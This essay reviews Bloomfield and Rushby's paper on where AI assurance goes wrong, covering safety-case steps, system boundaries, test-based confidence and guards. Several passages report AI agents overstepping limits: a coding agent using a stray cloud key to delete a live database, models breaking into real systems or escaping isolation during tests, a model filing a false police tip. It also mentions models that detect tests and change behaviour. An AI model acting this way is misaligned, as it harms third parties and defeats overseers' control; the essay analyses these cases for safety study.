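# Bloomfield and Rushby's "Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong"

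## The paper and the safety-engineering process behind it

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) is a paper by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who specialize in the safety of aircraft, nuclear plants and other systems in which a computer error could kill people. It compares how engineers establish that such systems are safe with how AI companies and governments try to do the same for advanced AI. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that AI developers leave out much of the work that an aircraft manufacturer has to do, and they suggest which parts of that work AI developers could adopt.

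Bloomfield began his career at Britain's state electricity generator, where he worked on control and safety systems for nuclear power stations, and in 1987 he founded the safety consultancy Adelard, according to City St George's profile page *Robin Bloomfield*. He is a professor at City St George's, University of London, and headed its Centre for Software Reliability for eight years. The centre, which dates from 1983, assesses risk in systems that depend on software. City St George's page *Centre for Software Reliability* lists reactor protection systems, medical infusion pumps and air traffic control as examples. Rushby joined SRI International, a Californian research institute, in 1983. On his home page, *John Rushby*, he describes his field as the design and assurance of critical systems, especially with formal methods, which let engineers use a computer to check a mathematical model of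 a design.

Both men have a long history with the structured safety case, a written argument that a system is safe. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins trace its conceptual basis to the 1990s, particularly to a group at the University of York and to Bloomfield and his colleague Peter Bishop at Adelard. Bloomfield and Rushby call themselves outsiders to AI who use the technology but don't research or develop it, although each had written about the assurance of AI software as early as 1988.

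Bloomfield and Rushby wrote the paper for an invite-only conference in the San Francisco Bay Area on 21 and 22 November 2024. The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body now called the AI Security Institute, organised it with the Centre for the Governance of AI for about 100 people. At a summit in Seoul earlier that year, 16 companies had promised to publish AI safety frameworks by February 2025. These frameworks are policies for identifying severe risks from the companies' most capable models and keeping those risks within limits. The organisers hoped to speed up this work, according to the AI Security Institute's *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks*. The UK government disclosed the guest list in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024) to a freedom-of-information request. Most of the research organisations on it work on AI or AI policy, but the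 list also includes City University of London, the University of York and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

The call for submissions listed twelve topics. Bloomfield and Rushby mainly address two: how companies could strengthen their frameworks with practices from other industries, and how the frameworks must change as AI systems become capable of posing intolerable risks. They briefly address a third, about companies that have no framework yet, and warn that these companies will feel pressure to copy existing ones instead of thinking the problem through. The paper is dated 16 December 2024, and they posted it to the preprint server arXiv on 7 January 2025. It condenses parts of their longer technical report, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, published in July 2024.

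### The vocabulary

Assurance is the work of establishing justified confidence that a system is safe enough for a given use. It differs from safety, since a bridge that nobody has inspected may be sound even though nobody has grounds to say so. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) similarly defines assurance as "grounds for sufficient confidence" that an AI system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk. The definition covers only operation within a defined scope, which is awkward for general-purpose AI.

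A hazard is a circumstance, arising from a system together with its environment, that could lead to harm. For example, a worn tyre is dangerous at speed on a wet road but not in a garage. To remove or reduce a hazard, engineers write safety requirements, which constrain what the system may do to its environment. An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and environment. "Safety case" is the older and narrower name, and Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Methodology for Safety Case Development*, list military systems, offshore oil, rail and nuclear power among the fields that require one. A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, that developers build into many applications.

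People in AI use "safety" for almost any harm, but Bloomfield and Rushby keep to the classical usage, in which safety concerns harm a system may do to its environment and security concerns harm the environment may do to the system. An autopilot that puts the aircraft into a dive on its own is a safety problem, while an intruder tampering with the autopilot's software is a security problem. If the tampering makes the aircraft dive, it is both.

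### Eight steps, from the environment to the assurance case

Bloomfield and Rushby's simplified account of the traditional process has eight steps. Their main example is an autopilot whose functions include holding an aircraft at a chosen altitude.

1. Environment. Engineers describe the world in which the system will work. For the autopilot this takes in the aircraft and its aerodynamics, the weather, the sensors and how often each one fails, the other equipment on board, and the crew. It matters that the crew are trained pilots, since an autopilot need not withstand everything that an untrained public might try with it.

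2. System requirements. These state the effect that the system must have on its environment and leave open how it will achieve it. In altitude-hold mode, the autopilot must keep the aircraft within some range of the chosen altitude.

3. Hazard analysis. Engineers look for circumstances in which the environment and the requirements could combine to cause harm. The nose might pitch down, for example, when nobody has commanded it to.

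4. Safety requirements. Engineers now constrain the system so that it avoids the hazards, and they set acceptable failure rates. For the gravest failures the standard is that engineers do not expect even one in the entire lifetime of all aircraft of one type. Civil aviation also has a rule that no single fault may bring about a catastrophe, which calls for defence in depth, or several layers of protection.

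5. Requirements validation. Engineers check that the safety requirements deal with every hazard. The work goes in loops, because a remedy can bring a hazard of its own. If the designers give the autopilot a second altitude sensor, they have to decide what it should do when the two sensors disagree. Bloomfield and Rushby give the case of a fire-suppression system in the electronics bay: once it is there, someone must work out what happens if it fails. The team goes round again until the list of hazards and requirements settles.

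6. System specification. This describes how the system is to work: which readings the autopilot takes, how it calculates a correction, how far it may move the control surfaces. Engineers who notice a new danger while writing it report the danger to the systems engineers, who may reopen step 5.

7. Implementation and verification. Programmers build the system, and verifiers establish that the specification and the finished product satisfy the safety requirements. They can do this in advance, by review, testing or proof, or while the system runs, with a guard, a simpler component that blocks unsafe actions. The more harm a failure could do, the more independent of the developers the verifiers have to be.

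8. Assurance case. The team argues from the results of the first seven steps that the autopilot is safe enough to fly. Regulators use the case to decide whether to let the aircraft into commercial service, and other people can use it to find fault with the reasoning. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend their own stricter way of building one, Assurance 2.0.

Much of the paper's argument depends on the distinction between validation and verification. Engineers validate the requirements by checking that they are the right ones, then verify that the system meets them. An autopilot can pass every check in step 7 and still fly into the ground if nobody anticipated the circumstance that would make it do so.

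The safety cases in step 8 are used across industries, but Habli and colleagues describe the evidence for their value as poor. They add that the value of most safety activities is also an open question, because their effects are hard to measure.

### The record in aviation

Bloomfield and Rushby cite experience as evidence for the process as a whole. They write that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification. They trace all such accidents to failures of requirements validation, which may in turn stem from a poor description of the environment, a missed hazard or a bad requirement, and ultimately from failings in the organisations involved. This record is surprising because the verification methods are so plain. Engineers mostly review code, run automated analysis on it and test it, with very little mathematical proof. The work is slow and expensive, but the industry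 knows how to do it.

Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A flight-control function called MCAS pushed the nose down whenever a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched too steeply into the airflow. MCAS relied on one such sensor at a time. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. In Bloomfield and Rushby's reading, the developers had not dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a single faulty sensor, so code that met its specification could still cause a crash.

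*The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014) provides independent evidence on this point. DO-178B, the main guidance for airborne software, is meant to ensure that software correctly implements the requirements it receives, so it corresponds closely to step 7. Writing before the 737 MAX crashes, Daniels found that no one had attributed the loss of an aircraft in passenger service to software failure, in a world fleet of more than 22,000 certified jets. Daniels also examined lesser incidents, using a compendium by the safety researcher Peter Ladkin. In most of them, the software had correctly implemented requirements that turned out to be unsafe in some unforeseen circumstance, as when a Lufthansa A320 ran off the end of the runway at Warsaw. Software did fail its requirements in some incidents, but Daniels counted "very few" of these.

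Other sources weaken the claim slightly further. *Safety Issues and Shortcomings With Requirements Definition, Validation, and Verification Processes* (DeSalvo and Fogarty, 2016), a Boeing study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, lists four root causes of problems in aircraft electronics. They include missing or wrong requirements and the incorrect implementation of correct requirements, which verification is meant to catch. The study looked specifically for requirements problems, so its findings cannot show which cause is more common, and they do not link faulty implementation to a fatal crash. In *A small taste of what we're up against*, a thread on a safety-engineering mailing list, one engineer accepted that the public record showed no passenger aircraft lost to a software fault but thought that there "well could have been" one, and named a Qantas flight in 2008 and a Boeing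 777 upset in 2005. The engineer also pointed out that the count depends on what one calls a software fault. If a specification leaves some behaviour open and the software then does something dangerous, an investigator could blame either the specification or the program.

So the claim holds for fatal accidents, with some allowance for how investigators classify them, but it is too strong for incidents in general. The reason for the good record is less clear. Daniels complained that after 22 years nobody had published data on why the guidance worked, and cited a comparison in which software at the strictest level did not have a significantly lower rate of anomalies than software one level down. Pilots may deserve some of the credit. When a sensor unit upset the Boeing 777 in 2005, the pilot switched off the autopilot and landed normally. In a 2011 paper that Daniels quotes, Rushby thought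 that safety culture, experience and conservatism might have contributed alongside the written standards; an AI company would not acquire these by adopting all eight steps.

### Where AI breaks the process

AI systems disrupt the process in two places, and Bloomfield and Rushby give a different cause for each. The trouble with steps 6 and 7 comes from machine learning. Programmers write an autopilot's rules and can explain what each one does. A learned model gets its behaviour from training on data, and its developers cannot explain in the same way why it gives a particular response. They therefore struggle to specify how it works, and verifiers have little to check it against except samples of its behaviour. In a later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers can assure traditional software because they know exactly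 how it works, but should treat AI components as untrusted black boxes because they lack that knowledge of them.

Steps 1 to 5 are hard to apply to foundation models because the models are so general. The designers of an autopilot know what type of aircraft it will fly. A foundation model may summarise medical notes in one product and operate a company's computers in another, and a mistake that is harmless in the first may be ruinous in the second. Its developer therefore has no definite environment to analyse for hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the companies that build the applications must carry out these steps, and that developers of foundation models should ask which general claims about their models would help those companies most.

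Under that division of labour, neither the developer nor the application company can complete all eight steps alone. The application company knows the use but has even less insight into the model than the developer, who cannot foresee the use. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, the safety engineers Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) also identify gaps that engineers would have to close before AI-based autonomous systems reach the integrity of conventional critical systems. They propose extending the conventional methods, but expect a combination of extensions to only partly reduce the gaps.

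Of the AI proposals they looked at, Bloomfield and Rushby consider "Guaranteed Safe AI" the closest to engineering practice. David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed it in 2024 as a family of approaches that aim at quantitative guarantees about how an AI system will behave. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency runs a related programme, Safeguarded AI. Guaranteed Safe AI has three core components: a model of the world, a formal safety specification, and a verifier that checks the AI system against them. Bloomfield and Rushby match these to steps 1, 4 and 7 and find the other five steps missing, though they allow that some may be implicit. They still want hazard analysis, requirements validation and the assurance case set out explicitly, because they regard those three steps as the most important and the most likely to fail.

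The aviation record partly supports this criticism. A verifier can prove that an AI system meets its safety specification, but the makers of the 737 MAX got the requirements themselves wrong, and proving that the software met them would not have prevented either crash. On the other hand, simple verification methods were enough for aviation because its engineers understood their software. Nobody understands a large learned model that well, so research that strengthens step 7 addresses a weakness in AI that aircraft did not have.

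Bloomfield and Rushby name three ways in which AI assurance might go wrong: it may address the wrong risks, use inadequate techniques for the risks it does address, or fail to communicate its claims effectively to the public and other stakeholders. They do not tie these failures to particular steps, but the two correspond fairly closely. A team that misdescribes the environment or overlooks a hazard in steps 1 to 5 will address the wrong risks, however good its tests are. A team that cannot explain how its model works will have weak techniques for steps 6 and 7. Communication could fail in step 8, where the team must use the assurance case to tell everyone else what it believes about the system and why they should believe it too.

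## The first failure: the wrong system and the wrong risks

A team can list the wrong dangers because it has misjudged what it is assessing. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that nobody can judge software safe by examining it alone, because safety is a property of a system in a particular environment. They point to the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies only aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software as part of a specific function on a specific aircraft. Software should still be well made, just as the metal in a wing should be good, and developers can show this in general terms through disciplined coding and testing. Bloomfield and Rushby find that much of the discussion of AI assurance concerns only this general quality.

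### Where the system ends

The system boundary separates what assessors treat as part of the system from what they treat as its environment. Engineers sometimes draw it too tightly, around the equipment, and in AI the same mistake is to draw it around the algorithm, which leaves out the people who use the system. Industrial guidance on human error mostly concerns trained operators, whereas the general public uses chatbots, often for purposes the designers never considered.

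Assurance that covers only the model also leaves out the company that runs the service and the channel it uses to send updates. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. An AI company with a global infrastructure could cause a similar failure without any fault in its model. Such failures also affect how reliable the model has to be. Suppose people will accept one serious failure of a service in 10,000 hours. If updates and outages already cause half that number of failures, the model may cause only one in 20,000 hours.

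*Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a small case in which Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model was told to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On a page about an unsolved killing, it filled in the Philadelphia police's tip form with a made-up sighting. Its instructions forbade logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. A spam filter caught the tip before it reached investigators. The instructions only listed prohibited actions, whereas a hazard analysis would have started with the people who receive what the model sends and how a false message could affect them.

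### What the Seoul documents left out

Bloomfield and Rushby criticise two documents from the Seoul summit of May 2024: an interim scientific report on advanced AI, edited by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and AI companies' commitments to publish safety frameworks. They agree with the report that safety is a property of whole systems. But the report excludes "narrow" AI, built for particular products, citing lack of time. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that general models had become good enough to replace custom software in narrow products, so the hazards of those products are now a concern for advanced AI safety. They also want assessors to consider harm caused by faults in the system, such as invented answers, as well as harm caused by malicious users.

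Bloomfield and Rushby read the commitments as concentrating on existential risks, in which a malicious user has access to a future system close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work. That reading is harsh, because the companies promised policies on severe risks, which include more than threats to humanity's survival. Their complaint about method is stronger, because they found no explanation of how anyone had chosen these particular worst cases, even though it is reasonable to assume a hostile environment, a hazardous application and a catastrophic result when nobody knows where a general model will be used. Other researchers had looked at healthcare, law and education and found very different hazards, to fairness, the environment and the economy.

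Bloomfield and Rushby also find no treatment of AI that is only fairly good, which they call AFGI, for Artificial Fairly General (or Fairly Good) Intelligence. People may lose their jobs to systems that are just good enough, or do their jobs worse because they rely on systems that are not good enough. Mediocre information may spread until people distrust institutions and assume that they already know the answers. None of this requires a malicious user. A minor risk can also become intolerable when it recurs at scale. An error that occurs once in a million uses would occur a thousand times a day in a service with a billion daily uses.

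*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, has since described everyday harms from AI. Its examples include AI that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and AI that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. The committee warns that such harms may happen very quickly and at a huge scale. Its examples mostly concern discrimination, privacy and unfair treatment, so they support looking at ordinary uses of AI but are not evidence for or against the predictions about jobs and public trust.

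### Representative applications and justified worst cases

As a remedy, Bloomfield and Rushby propose an open survey of hazards across many possible applications, with careful definitions of "catastrophic" and "existential". Companies and governments would then pick representative applications and take them through the eight steps, especially analysing hazards and writing and validating safety requirements. For example, a tool that summarises hospital notes has known readers, so an analyst can ask what a doctor will do if the summary omits an allergy. Bloomfield and Rushby think people can judge whether an assurance technique is adequate only at this level of detail.

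They leave much of this work to the companies that build applications. But the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, and that these organisations often have fewer resources and are not best placed to identify risks. Published analyses of representative applications would give them a starting point, but developers would still have to supply information about their models.

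No survey can list every circumstance, so nuclear engineers use design basis events, which are justified worst cases that a plant must withstand. Examples are the largest credible tsunami and the biggest projectile that might hit the reactor building. A plant that can survive the largest wave can also survive smaller ones, so one analysis covers countless cases. Engineers may also use a distribution of how likely events of different sizes are. The equivalent in security is a design basis threat, which describes the attackers that the defences must stop.

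Bloomfield and Rushby concede that it may be difficult to list enough events for AI. Part of the difficulty is that nobody can rank requests to a language model the way engineers rank waves by height. A model may handle an extreme request correctly and fail on a milder one, so success in the "worst" case is weak evidence that it will handle the rest. The method works better for quantities outside the model, such as how much money an agent can spend or how many machines it can reach, because an upper limit on these covers every smaller amount.

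### Who decides which risks are tolerable

Analysis can estimate a risk, but it cannot settle whether people should have to bear it. Bloomfield and Rushby treat this as a social and political decision that depends on who carries the risk and who benefits. A British public inquiry into nuclear safety led to *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), in which the Health and Safety Executive explains how it makes such decisions. People seem to tolerate deaths from cars more readily than deaths from aircraft or trains, and Bloomfield and Rushby report a judgement that death by autonomous vehicle is 100 times less tolerable than death in an accident that a human driver starts. For AI, someone will have to compare many small harms, such as distress from conversations with chatbots, with the chance that an AI-controlled chemical plant injures people nearby.

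The UK has not made this decision for advanced AI. According to Rough's *AI safety* (2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, the government has interpreted AI safety broadly, as the prevention and mitigation of accidental or deliberate harms. But this definition does not set a limit. On 18 November 2026, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth*, a report on the UK's arrangements. The first of the ten gaps it identifies is the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The committee wants the government to decide which risks society should accept, with advice from researchers and accountability to Parliament. The UK has no legislative framework for the safety of the most capable models, and the AI Security Institute depends on companies' voluntary cooperation.

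Twelve days later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for international agreement on four guardrails: human control over AI, openness about its risks, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, notes in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) that they echo many of the principles in the committee's report. None of the four specifies how much risk is acceptable. The AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, and those standards could address this.

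### Planning for recovery

Bloomfield and Rushby also want developers to plan for what happens after something goes wrong. In their four-state model, a system begins in an OK state. A fault can put it into an error state. A well-designed system may then return to normal without interrupting the service. If the error escalates, the system should fail safely, with as little loss as possible. If that does not work, it reaches a state of loss, and people have to recover from an accident.

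*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an incident that illustrates the four states. In April 2026 a coding agent was working for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system where programmers try out changes. This was the OK state, and the company could have helped keep the agent there by leaving no other credentials within its reach. The agent then hit a credential problem, looked for a workaround and found a key to the company's cloud provider in an unrelated file. The system was now in an error state, although nobody had lost anything. An alarm on unexpected use of the key could have prompted someone to cancel the key and put the agent back to work.

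The system could still have failed safely. If the provider had held any deletion of live data until a person confirmed it, the agent would have stopped and the task would have been late. Instead, the agent deleted the storage volume holding the company's live database, and the system reached the state of loss. Recovery then depends on having a copy that the same key cannot reach, but PocketOS kept its backups close to the database.

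Some losses cannot be reversed, such as leaked secrets, an example Bloomfield and Rushby give. Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, is similar because the developer cannot recall the copies. For this kind of reason, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants stronger safeguards for irreversible releases.

Bloomfield and Rushby divide resilience, the capacity to return to normal after a shock, into two types. Type 1 covers events that the designers planned for, and engineers can often achieve it with spare components and fault tolerance. Type 2 covers events they did not plan for, including known dangers that people dismissed as incredible. The tsunami that flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011 was higher than the plant's defences were designed to withstand, so recovering from it required type 2 resilience. More varied equipment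 and spare resources can help with type 2, but they may cost more and weaken type 1.

The four-state model suits sudden accidents better than gradual harms. Bloomfield and Rushby ask developers to consider chronic risks, such as declining trust in institutions, as well as acute ones. But trust may decline for years without a clear moment when society passes from OK to error. They do not explain who would notice the decline or what a safe failure would look like.

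### The 2026 test incidents

Between July and September 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. An assessor who drew the system boundary around the model alone would have studied its hacking ability and missed the danger of the test. If the boundary had included the test network and the people who configured it, an accidental connection would have been an obvious hazard. The testers could then have checked the connection before each run, added a second barrier and set an alarm for outside traffic. They might also have noticed that the isolated network and the simulation instructions could fail together, because opening the network made the instructions false and gave a model that relied on them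 less reason to stop.

The models were also at fault. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) found that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It judged this behaviour misaligned, meaning contrary to what the developers intended, but found no sign that the models had tried to conceal anything in the four cases. Better isolation could have prevented the break-ins, but it would not have changed how the models treated such evidence. This matters for any agent with legitimate access to real systems, because isolating the agent completely would make it useless. The incidents support a wider boundary, but they count against the advice in Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 position paper to stop trying to align AI models.

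Isolation can also fail when it is switched on. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal tests in which the company's models, running with reduced safeguards, circumvented controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. A wider system boundary would have included those controls, but to make them strong enough, the testers also needed a good estimate of what the models could do.

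OpenAI had not instructed its agents to target Hugging Face, so a risk analysis that starts with malicious users would have missed this incident too. After the incident, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the UK's AI minister to ask whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

### Is AGI remote?

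In 2024 Bloomfield and Rushby asked companies to consider fairly good AI alongside existential risks. By October 2025 their view had hardened. In their position paper, they call the threats from AGI and superintelligence remote, because AGI requires "real intelligence", which current technology is a long way from delivering. They describe attention to speculative existential risks as a distraction that amounts to regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own interests. They add that humanity owes its power to cooperation, society and culture, not specifically to intelligence.

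Later events count against this judgement. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with the claim about intelligence, and it shows AI agents working together on a large scale. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluator METR, estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

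The directors of the AI Security Institute are more cautious. De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but called themselves "highly uncertain" about this. Burnham read the warning to a parliamentary committee. The forecasts may prove wrong, but a government can no longer plan as if AGI were remote.

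Bloomfield and Rushby's ranking of priorities depends on that assumption, especially their advice to move attention away from existential risks. Their hope that society will adapt also partly depends on it, since adaptation takes time. Their case for wider boundaries, their complaint about unexplained worst cases, and the need for a public decision on tolerable risk do not. They also argue that an existential threat requires massive assurance even at low probability, and that regulators instead attend to trivial tests and protections inside the models. This argument is stronger without the assumption, because the shortfall is more urgent if AGI is close. They suggest that the response would have to come from outside the system through "coordinated destructive resistance", but they do not explain how that would work.

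### Can anyone draw the boundary?

Austin Long, a doctoral student in the safety-assurance community at the University of York, argues in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (2026) that it is unclear how to apply safety engineering to advanced AI, or whether it works there, because anyone who tries immediately meets unsolved scientific problems. Researchers study the same problems in agent foundations, which concerns what agents are and how they reason and pursue goals. Long pictures the system boundary as a border on a large diagram of causes. If assessors draw it too small, they miss risks they are responsible for, and if they draw it too big, they have to address risks they cannot control. After drawing the boundary, they usually assess the system for specified conditions and for its intended use.

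A highly capable agent makes each of these choices harder. It might write new software or persuade someone to act for it, and it is unclear whether that software or person is inside or outside the border. It might also operate outside the conditions the engineers specified, as OpenAI's models did. Unlike ordinary components, which fail by accident, an agent may find a gap that the analysts overlooked.

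Bloomfield and Rushby's best reply is that a boundary records who is responsible for what, and engineers can draw it without a theory of agency. They can put everything the developer controls inside it, including the model's permissions, its network and the staff who run it. Many of the hazards outside it do not depend on how the model works. A deleted database is a loss whatever process inside the model led to the deletion. Bloomfield and Rushby make a related point about nuclear reactors, where a few measurements of temperature, pressure and flow are enough to keep the core within safe limits without a detailed model of its interior. Engineers can also change an agent's environment to suit their analysis. If they cannot predict what the agent will do with live data, they can withhold the data. Anthropic's testers also did not need new science to discover that their network was connected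 to the internet.

This reply works as long as people can limit what an AI system reaches. As systems become better at defeating limits, analysts need to know more about their abilities and behaviour before they can list the hazards or decide how strong a barrier must be. Long's scientific problems then return. The AI Security Institute has said there is no reliable proof that current safety methods will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Bloomfield and Rushby could answer that, as in aviation, a team that cannot show its system is safe should not be allowed to operate it. However, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that nobody in the UK has adequate powers to restrict or halt the deployment of an AI model.

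## Why testing gives too little confidence, and what the authors would add

A company that has found the right hazards still has to show that its system avoids them. Bloomfield and Rushby's second concern is that the techniques for showing this in AI are too weak. They want an assurance case to establish both how safe the system is and how confident the assessors can be in that assessment. Safety is often expressed as a failure rate, such as less than one failure in a billion hours. Confidence is the assessors' own probability that they are right, so assessors who are 95% confident should expect to be wrong one time in twenty.

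An engineer may be almost certain that an autopilot fails less than once in 10,000 hours, but only half convinced that it fails less than once in a billion hours. A safety claim therefore means little until the assessor says how confident they are in it.

More critical systems must fail less often, and assessors need more confidence in them. Bloomfield and Rushby expect both requirements to differ by orders of magnitude between everyday systems and those that could do serious harm. A cut-down assessment may be enough for an internet-connected fridge. Putting more effort into the same methods would not be enough for a flight control system, because critical systems need different methods of development and justification.

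### How long a test would have to run

A system that fails at a constant rate of λ per hour has a probability of e^(−λt) of running for t hours without failing. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, testers must run the system without failure until this probability drops to 5%, which takes about 3/λ hours.

The following figures are calculated from this standard formula and do not appear in the paper. To support a rate below 10⁻⁴ per hour, or one failure in 10,000 hours, testers need about 30,000 failure-free hours, which is 3.4 years. To support a rate below 10⁻⁹, the figure aviation uses for its most serious failures, they need about 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years. If the system fails once during testing, they need even longer.

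*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives a similar example for a system that acts only on demand, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown system. If it handles 4,602 test demands without failing, testers can be 99% confident that it fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. This requires that each kind of demand occur as often in the tests as in real use, and that the testers recognise every failure.

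AI companies could collect the hours more easily than aircraft makers, since 100,000 copies of a model running in parallel would reach 3 billion hours in 3.4 years. The two conditions are much harder to meet. A general-purpose model has no settled pattern of use for testers to copy, and users may not notice a subtle error in a legal summary. The model may also treat a test differently from real work. The financial journalist 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that OpenAI tells teams in its 2026 training guidelines to watch for models that recognise a test and adjust their behaviour.

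If the conditions hold, raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more hours of testing. But if testers think there is a 5% chance that their tests do not resemble real use, running more of the same tests will not remove that doubt.

### When the claim itself may be wrong

Bishop and colleagues calculate how much such a doubt can raise the probability of failure. Suppose an assessor believes that a system's probability of failing on demand is at most p, but sees a probability x that this claim is wrong. In the worst case consistent with these beliefs, the system fails with probability p if the claim is right and on every demand if it is wrong. The overall probability of failure is then (1 − x)p + x, which equals x + p − xp.

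Under this bound, an assessor who needs to rely on a failure probability of 10⁻³ and has evidence for 10⁻⁴ must be about 99.91% confident in the stronger figure. With 95% confidence, the assessor cannot rely on anything better than one failure in 20 demands, even if the original claim was one in a billion. Confidence has to rise along with safety because the bound includes the assessor's doubt in full, and that doubt is usually much larger than the claimed failure probability.

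Bishop and colleagues themselves consider the bound too conservative to be useful on its own. It improves quickly as the system runs without failure. An assessor who is 99% confident that the failure probability is below 0.0005 can at first rely only on a bound of about 0.0105, but 50 failure-free demands lower it to 0.00057. The bound stays above 0.0005 however many more demands succeed, unless the assessor also thinks there is some chance that the system has no faults. If the assessor puts that chance at 50%, 1,000 failure-free demands lower the bound to about 0.00019.

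Bishop and colleagues think an expert could plausibly hold such a belief about a system with simple functions, a simple design and some formal verification. It would be hard to hold about large language models because they have what Bloomfield and Rushby call "huge numbers of individually rare defects".

A fallback claim can also limit how much doubt about the main claim raises the estimated probability of failure. In workshop slides, the dependability researcher Strigini (2025) gives the example of an analyst who is 90% confident that a system's failure probability is 10⁻⁷, but expects 10⁻² if that claim is wrong. The overall probability is then about 10⁻³, 10,000 times worse than the main claim. But safety analyses often contain unused evidence that would support an intermediate figure, such as 10⁻⁴, even if the main claim were wrong. Using that figure would bring the overall probability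 down to about 10⁻⁵. For AI, a fallback could come from limits outside the model that hold even if the assessors have misjudged it.

### What red-teaming and other tests can support

AI developers rely heavily on red-teaming, in which people attack a model to bring out harmful behaviour. They also run random tests and robustness checks, which alter an input slightly to see whether the response is still acceptable. These are black-box methods, because testers see the inputs and outputs but do not understand what happens between them. Bloomfield and Rushby write that these methods "deliver very low confidence".

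That is fair for critical claims but too sweeping for modest ones. A few thousand realistic random tests can support a claim of one failure in 1,000 uses, which may be good enough for a tool that drafts emails. Red-teaming does not produce a failure rate, because attackers search for weak spots instead of sampling ordinary use. If they find one, the developer learns something definite, but if they find none, more skilled attackers still might. Robustness checks cover only inputs close to those the testers started with.

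Bloomfield and Rushby think that AI evaluation lacks theories for inferring how a deployed system will behave from its test results, or for getting "from something measured to something useful". Aviation has some theories of this kind. In MC/DC testing, engineers run tests until they have shown that each condition in each of a program's decisions can change the outcome by itself. They measure that they ran these tests and found no errors. A theory of how the tests relate to the program's structure then lets them conclude something useful, such as that the program contains no unreachable code. An AI developer may measure that a model refused 10,000 harmful requests, but the useful claim is that it will refuse the harmful requests people invent next year. No accepted theory connects the two, because nobody can say in general which differences between requests will change the model's response.

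Knowing how a system works can replace a great deal of testing. Bloomfield and Rushby use the example of fears that a civil nuclear reactor might explode like a bomb. Engineers can answer that the core, by design, contains too little fissile material to do so. This is a much stronger argument than a calculation that a core with enough material would probably not explode. Aircraft engineers likewise relied on understanding their software rather than testing it for 342,000 years.

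But they do not have numerical proof either. Bishop and colleagues call the 10⁻⁹ requirement controversial and cite it as an example of a target so demanding that high confidence of meeting it may never be feasible. So it would be unfair to reject an AI system merely because nobody has demonstrated such a figure. The stronger objection is that its developers have no comparable understanding to offer instead.

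### Guards

Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore reduce how much anyone has to trust the AI. In their longer report, they propose surrounding it with a hierarchy of less complex systems. Some of these are conventional components that engineers can assure to a high level, and the main one is the guard.

A guard is suitable when a result is hard to produce but easier to check. For example, planning routes for 500 delivery vans is difficult, but a short program can confirm that no van is overloaded and no driver exceeds the legal hours. The safety claim then depends mainly on this guard, which may be simple enough for an assessor to believe it has no faults. If a plan breaks either limit, the guard rejects it and the deliveries are late.

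The approach fails when checking an output is as hard as producing it. A second doctor may have to repeat the whole examination to confirm a difficult diagnosis. A guard also needs something safe to do after it blocks an action. A coding agent can usually stop and wait for a person, but a car cannot safely switch off in the fast lane of a motorway.

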